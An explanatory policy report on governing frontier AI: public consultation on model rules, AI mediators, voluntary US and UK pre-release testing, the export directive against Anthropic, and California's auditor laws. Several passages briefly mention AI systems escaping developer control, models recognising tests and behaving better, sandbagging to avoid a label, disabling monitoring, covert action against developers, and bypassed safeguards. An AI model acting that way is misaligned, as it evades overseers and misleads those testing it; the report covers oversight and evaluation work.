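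OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and tested which ones brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response by hand would take too long with many more participants.

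OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the software vendor OwnYourAI, reproduces some of their decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Despite considerable support for allowing erotica for consenting adults, it postponed doing so until it had developed better safeguards.

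OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the exercise with several improvements to the Model Spec of 12 September 2025. The notes on later updates, up to August 2026, mention no further round of public input. A new rule in the Spec may not change how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind it or fail to produce the intended behaviour.

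In January 2026 the company's researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of the reasons behind people's preferences. It contains about 15,000 criteria for answering 986 requests. On whether universal basic income would help the economy, for instance, participants wanted evidence from real trials but disagreed about whether the model should take a side. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views.

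The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, using new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore predict a crowd's average preference better than they predict an individual member's.

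### AI mediators and representatives

Asking people to vote or rank answers gives them little chance to persuade one another. AI might help by drafting a statement that a group can accept. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported an experimental system for doing this, the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a statement, then revised it after the group criticised it.

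Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest advantage. People may also like a statement because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to drop uncommon views and exaggerate agreement. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might mention only "community impact".

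Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago gave each person an AI representative (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). Each agent interviewed the person it represented, then argued for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI wrote the policy.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions with invented people on how to govern large groups of AI agents. The agents always agreed as early as the rules allowed. To create real conflicts, the researchers then had them divide a budget among four priorities, including consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

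They measured each person's influence by comparing the budget that person wanted with the final one:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. The similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

In 5,947 of these simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred budget in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models tested. A fair process would therefore have to stop people from gaining influence by buying a better model or writing more aggressive instructions.

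Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans to try three methods each. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy 6.1. The researchers calculate that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ten-point scale agents closed only a little over half the gap.

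The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a discussion among people. Participants who joined the discussion talked only to four AI agents. They were evenly split when asked whether they would prefer an agent to a discussion among humans.

### Can simulated citizens replace real ones?

If an agent represents a real person rather than an invented citizen, that person can at least complain when the agent gets something wrong. Anthis and colleagues used invented people to develop their system but did not intend them to forecast human behaviour accurately. They cite research in which agents assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's default views during a debate.

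Simulations can still help find faults before a real consultation. A developer could test whether a confusing question produces contradictory replies, or whether one aggressive agent can dominate a discussion. Using simulations to decide whether claimants accept Alder's errors would be much harder to justify. A model can produce an objection that a disabled claimant might plausibly raise, but it may miss a problem that few claimants have written about, and actual claimants would have had no chance to correct the mistake.

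Even accurate predictions would leave out some of the effects of taking part. In the trial with real people, those who joined the discussion changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for those who sent an agent. This small but statistically significant difference is consistent with people learning more by taking part. For this reason, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should help citizens understand and discuss a question without replacing their judgment.

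AI agents may be most useful for subjects that people can't discuss directly. An agent could examine trade secrets or details of a security weakness and argue for its owner's priorities without revealing that information. But the owner would have no way to check whether the agent had got a good deal.

### Can a company ignore the answer?

Critics call public consultation by companies "participation washing" when it has no real influence. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the subject, the participants and the method for turning opinions into rules. They asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but neither company's exercise let the public decide whether to train or release a more dangerous model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that work like theirs could distract from public input into such decisions.

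The companies also kept the final decision. Anthropic did not have to use the public's constitution in its products, and OpenAI's staff could reject any proposal. OpenAI is also less likely to adopt proposals that affect the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, which users and businesses cannot override. In terms of the Democracy Levels, both exercises were only advisory.

A refusal can still be reasonable. Participants in OpenAI's study considered each request separately, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if a political campaign used ChatGPT to send a different message to every voter. People outside the study would bear much of the resulting harm. OpenAI also published its data and some of its reasons, which makes its decisions easier to criticise, but nobody outside the company could overrule it if those reasons were bad.

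Some improvements would be easy to make. An independent organisation could choose the questions, and participants could add their own. Before its staff decide, a company could ask participants whether its final proposals match what they meant, which OpenAI did not do. It could later test released models to see whether the adopted rules had any effect. But none of these changes would oblige a company to hold another consultation after an unwelcome result.

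### A People's AI Constitution Council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes to create that pressure through government purchasing. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans, selected by lottery for two-year terms, would choose three constitutions. Developers seeking certain federal contracts would have to train their models to follow one of them. They could still sell other models to other customers, though Frazier expects many businesses to prefer models that meet the federal standard.

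Council members would first spend three months learning about AI. They would then choose from constitutions submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would check the submissions for serious flaws and test how models trained on them behave. The choices would last two years, but CAISI could reconvene the Council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

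This would give the public more power than either company's experiment did, because a developer would lose business by ignoring the result. Frazier contrasts it with Facebook's attempt to let users vote on some of its policies, an attempt that failed because too few took part. The Council would need only 100 people, but each would have to commit far more time than a user who casts a vote.

Developers would keep considerable influence. They could use large legal and research teams to prepare the constitutions they submit, and industry experts would help write the Council's training materials. A company could also pick whichever of the three constitutions restricted it least. The Council could limit this problem by approving only constitutions it would be content for every developer to use.

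A federal purchasing rule would not apply to the benefits office considering Alder, which belongs to a state, unless the state adopted the same standard. Training Alder on an approved constitution also might not make it behave accordingly. To enforce the contract, the government would need tests that show whether a model follows its principles, which Anthropic's experiment did not have.

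## Government testing before release

A government has to be able to test a model to enforce a rule about how it behaves. The United States and the United Kingdom test frontier models before release, but mostly for dangerous abilities, and only when the developer agrees. In June 2026 President Trump set up a more formal American review, which is also voluntary. Ten days later his administration used a different power against Anthropic, which withdrew two models that customers were already using.

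### Alder's route through the review

Trump created the review on 2 June through Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models with "advanced cyber capabilities". It doesn't define the term, which presumably includes finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be reviewed if it lacked advanced cyber capabilities.

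Suppose Alder's developer has nearly finished training it. The developer can ask the government whether Alder is a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the classified test for this and set the threshold. The NSA, an intelligence agency, acts here for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. After consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, the NSA's director decides whether Alder is covered.

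If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access to Alder for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The idea is that organisations such as banks and utilities can use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get something similar. (The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs.)

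The 30 days end when the partners get Alder, possibly well before the public does. If officials received it on 1 March, the partners could have it from 31 March, and the developer would choose when to sell it to everyone else. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and that the final order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered.

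Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so even Alder's developer might not learn how the model performed. The developer can also release Alder whatever the results, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. An official who believed Alder could shut down a power grid would have to either persuade the developer to wait or find another law to use.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can keep its model out of the review but can't stop it from being labeled a covered model, and that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers covered models strong candidates for export controls. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warns that a voluntary review can become an expected standard once most large companies take part, which would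 put pressure on any that stay out.

Until that happens, the review has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and officials might not have enough time to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems would give attackers a new target.

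### The American and British testing centres

The main civilian tester in the United States is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The tasks listed on its official NIST page include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The page lists no power to block a release.

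Three companies signed agreements in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were never released to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. NIST (2026) explained that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions are useful because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one if a criminal gets past its safeguards. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House publicly urged it to do so.

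CAISSI is small and unsettled. In November the ABC News report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was hired in April and lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs it temporarily. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August, though NIST still lists draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, and work on Chinese models. The public can therefore learn more from CAISSI about some Chinese models than about the American ones that most Americans use.

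The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, in 2023 without an act of Parliament. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also depends on developers to grant access, but it has more money to hire specialists and has published research, testing software and some results on named models.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | NSA, under Order 14409 |
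|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Commerce Department programme | Government department programme | Executive order |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million, from the ratio above | No new money in the order |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Publishes | Guidance, assessments of Chinese models | Research, tools, some model results | Nothing required |
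| Can stop a release | No | No | No |

The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the American centre. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Supporters told ABC News that the move could bring CAISSI more attention and money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. An elected president has a good claim to supervise a federal agency, but voters can't judge that supervision without seeing the findings, as CAISSI's published reports used to let them do.

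### Secret tests and elected representatives

The NSA's role raises a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's role, since other agencies help write the test under the order. But they may not provide much of a check, because the director alone makes the final decision.

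The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would protect the tests from company influence better than from government influence, because an assessor that disagreed with the NSA would be contradicting part of the Defense Department, which funds the centres.

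The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. A bank that gets Alder two months before its rivals can repair its systems earlier and may find other profitable uses for the model, so the choice of partners affects competition as well as security.

There is a good case for keeping some of this testing secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed hacking tests could help malicious groups evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on them to avoid the label.

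These reasons apply to the test but not to the rules of the review. The White House finished its framework for the review by the August deadline but refused to publish it, although The Next Web reported that the framework, unlike the test and threshold, was not classified. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the administration went through a draft with selected companies on 4 August. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful attended, and smaller developers complained. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that this favoured large firms, which could plan around rules their competitors had not read. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would prevent developers from sharing models with foreign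 governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to the British institute, which has no legal right to see the models.

Members of Congress can see information that the public can't. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the NSA, have staff with security clearances and can question the agency's director in private. The Senate confirms the director, Congress sets the agency's budget, and an inspector general can investigate complaints. Democrats will chair both committees from January 2027, so members from outside the president's party will decide what to examine.

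The president must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but officials could argue that testing a commercial product isn't one. Congress could settle the question by requiring a classified report on every model the NSA tests. The committees could then compare the results with what happened after release. If the NSA cleared Alder in March and criminals used it to break into hospitals in May, members could ask whether the test had missed something.

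Committee members would still find it hard to tell voters what they had learned. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining how. The public found out two years later from leaked documents. To avoid a repeat, Congress could also require a public report with figures of little use to a hacker: how many models officials tested, how many they labelled, how long they took, and how often a developer released a model against their advice.

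### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

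The department did not publish the letter or its reasons. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The fear was that users could then have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence against its account.

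Fable 5 went through the kind of testing that the executive order encourages. Before its launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours to attack the model's safeguards. The US government still restricted the model after release. A voluntary review therefore does not guarantee that officials will accept the result or that testers will find every weakness.

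Congress had not passed a law on withdrawing AI models, so the department relied on export law. One provision it cited, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows officials to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawfare, a legal publication, found this kind of legal basis at least plausible on its face.

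Mayer Brown was more doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill to regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. The military intelligence provision also names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

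Export law is also poorly suited to controlling a dangerous model, because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's own Canadian engineers could not.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's authority (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026; The Next Web, 2026). Three days later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Legion then dropped its case, according to its law firm (Spencer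 Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful, so a later administration could try the same thing.

Other developers probably noticed the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A request like this is harder to refuse when the government has just restricted a competitor's product.

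The episode shows that a government can act within days, which is important if a model is dangerous. But the department did not explain its decision publicly or give Anthropic a hearing, and elected legislators had no part in the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recorded speculation that officials had singled the company out, because they had labelled it a security risk earlier in the year. The department could have answered that suspicion by publicly describing the threat it saw and the steps that would fix it.

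### Promises and proposals

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes the description of the accord as "morally binding" and sees it as another in a series of industry promises. A company that broke the accord might face embarrassment, but only if someone discovered the violation.

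Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for binding rules. On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported his call for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

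The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it shapes its successor. Suppose Alder's successor would take 180 days to build with the developer's existing models, and Alder would double the pace. Without a wait, the work would take 90 days. With a 60-day wait, the developer would finish a third of the work at the old pace and the rest in another 60 days, for a total of 120. As long as the wait ends before the work does:

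delay = wait × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

A 60-day wait therefore delays the work by 30 days if Alder doubles the pace. If Alder makes the work ten times faster, the same wait delays it by 54 days, so it takes 72 days instead of 18. The rule would delay research most when AI was speeding it up most, which is also when people would have the least time to notice a problem.

Much would depend on how the rule defines "much stronger". A developer might avoid the wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that outsiders examined. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, which could show whether the rule is practical. However, two weeks leaves much less time to find a subtle fault.

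According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could afford tests that would strain a smaller rival, but the proposed wait would also restrict Anthropic, which relies on Claude for much of its research. Congress could best answer Sacks's suspicion by writing the details without relying on Anthropic's draft.

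Kornbluh reports that the SAFE AI Act, planned by Congress members Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would have testers check models before release or broad internal use. The government would assign the testers, so a developer could not pick a lenient one. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would have technical, health and security agencies define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, much as laboratories do for germs. The agencies would have six months to publish these standards.

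### Voluntary review or mandatory approval

Under a voluntary review, the government has to discover a danger and then find a law that lets it act. Mandatory approval would instead require the company to show that its model met a standard before releasing it. This matters most for published model weights, which nobody can take back. It also matters for dangers that the current American test, which measures hacking ability, leaves out. Kornbluh cites an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, in which staff posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. The current test would probably miss the bombing plans.

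Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and it argued in June that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness would halt new releases across the industry. If that is right, an approval system that required perfect safeguards would amount to a ban on new models, so legislators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Government testing also needs money. Kornbluh compares CAISSI's $10 million with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends each year on overseeing drugs. If Congress required approval without paying for more testers, officials would either delay models or approve them after a superficial review.

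Delay would do harm even with enough staff. If Alder could find flaws in hospital software, a three-month wait would leave those flaws open for longer, possibly while attackers used a similar foreign model. Early access would reduce this harm, but only for the trusted partners who received it. A small developer that spends $20 million a month would use up $60 million before it could sell anything. Officials may also be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they held up. These are reasons to require approval only for the most capable models and to set a firm deadline for each decision.

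Political misuse is the more serious worry, because a government that can block Alder on safety grounds can also use that power to punish its developer for criticising the president. In February and March 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record the government later submitted to justify these measures "slim". NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and says the government will probably fight the ruling. The case was separate from the June directive and doesn't prove that the directive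 was also retaliation.

The fear that officials will misuse a power to block models is a strong argument against making that power vague, but a weaker one against having a statute at all, because the administration acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 without one. The Institute for Law & AI regards the use of old powers with no due process for the company as a serious problem that Congress should fix quickly. A new law could require officials to apply a published standard, give written reasons and let the company appeal to a judge who can read classified evidence. The appeal would have to be fast, because a developer may already have replaced a blocked model after six months, which is how long it took Judge Lin to rule after the first measures against Anthropic.

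## Independent auditors and whistleblowers

Government testers see only what a developer agrees to show them, usually a nearly finished model. Auditors and employees can see more of what happens inside the company. An *independent auditor* is an outside body that checks a developer's claims or compliance with rules and reports what it finds. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing, often against the employer's wishes. Both can reveal decisions a developer would otherwise keep private, but the developer usually chooses the auditor and can dismiss the employee.

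### An audit from start to finish

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an outside audit every year. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how this requirement works. Suppose the law covers the developer of Alder.

The developer first hires an auditor to check whether it has met the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. If the developer promised in the framework that two outside teams would test Alder's biological safeguards, the auditor looks for evidence that both did so. The law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, such as contracts and test records. The Great American AI Act would also have given auditors access to staff, who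 may know about problems that nobody wrote down.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary for the public. If the auditor finds that only one team tested Alder, officials have to decide how to respond.

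An audit may achieve little if no rule forbids what the auditor finds. In the 1980s, an audit showed that American Airlines' booking software listed the airline's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this to Congress as the competitive reason for building the system. Regulators eventually wrote rules against the practice.

### Checking claims and judging risk

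Auditors can check whether two teams tested Alder mostly by looking at evidence. Judging whether Alder is safe enough to release also requires deciding how much danger is acceptable, and auditors have no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A reader who saw only the first conclusion would miss a possible failure of the company's warning system.

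Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors concentrate on verifying or disproving a developer's safety claims. For example, Alder's developer might claim that Alder has never tried to disable its monitoring during internal use, and an auditor could search the records for a counterexample. However, a developer may avoid making a claim it expects to fail, so someone else should be able to add claims for auditors to check.

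### California's two auditing laws

Two California bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature. An early version would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

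A later version dropped this protection and proposed a state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The legislature removed the commission and the standards on 24 August. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the changes but still called a state system for these auditors premature.

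The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. They may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them for conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. In a lawsuit, an audit under these standards now counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

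SB 813 requires each designated organisation to report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include findings about particular companies, so legislators might not learn whether a model like Alder passed the organisation's tests.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors more strictly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must first join a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess their own work. Anyone who had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months can't take part, and auditors can't seek a job there during the audit. An earlier version also banned them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor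 could sign a favourable report on Alder and accept a job from its developer days later.

Auditors must tell the company about any gaps in the evidence or access they received. This is useful because finding no problems means little if the auditor couldn't see the relevant records. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, but they will seldom see enough of an audit to recognise it.

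California has repeatedly considered making audits compulsory. A draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general. The legislature removed this requirement, and as of July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could find no enacted California bill requiring independent audits of AI. Business groups argued that the profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked common standards. This objection was reasonable, but few firms will train AI auditors until someone has to hire them. Setting standards for auditors first, as California has done, may be a sensible solution if an audit requirement follows.

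The state's November 2026 proposal would add that requirement. Governor Newsom described it as "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight". Continuous checks matter because a yearly audit could miss a model that a developer trains, uses internally and replaces within a few months. A compulsory system would also make state recognition of an auditor, now an optional credential, close to a licence. Newsom has told agencies to speed up work on both laws. The ordinary deadlines are more than a year away for SB 813 and two years away for the register.

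### The pledges of employee-like access

Companies have meanwhile begun to let some auditors in voluntarily. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. Such tests come too late to prevent harm from internal use. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

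On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. Landemore recounts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge within hours. Companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord that month also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but said less about access.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, which gives it practical experience but also a commercial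 reason to stay on good terms with developers.

By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company also named the nonprofit SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools.

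On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report and a second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it also said that much of the omitted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without access to it, other experts can't check whether they would have read it differently.

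OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

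The terms differ from those at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited by agreed rules | Selected models, tests and records |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them | OpenAI can request them |
| Can disclose that redactions affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

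Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about such models, which is a serious restriction. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes about access to that committee.

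If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research about a problem, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can refuse to confirm it, but Apollo may then disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' criticism that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without a legal requirement, but agreed that it had not kept the September pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo might therefore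 be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

These are early pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. For now, each company can decide how much of its pledge to carry out. An outsider can embarrass the company by publicising a refusal but can't force it to hand over the records.

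### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Landemore's broader objection to the pledges is that developers hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. A rival company or government has little reason to trust the result. Even an honest auditor may hesitate to criticise a client that can hire someone else next year.

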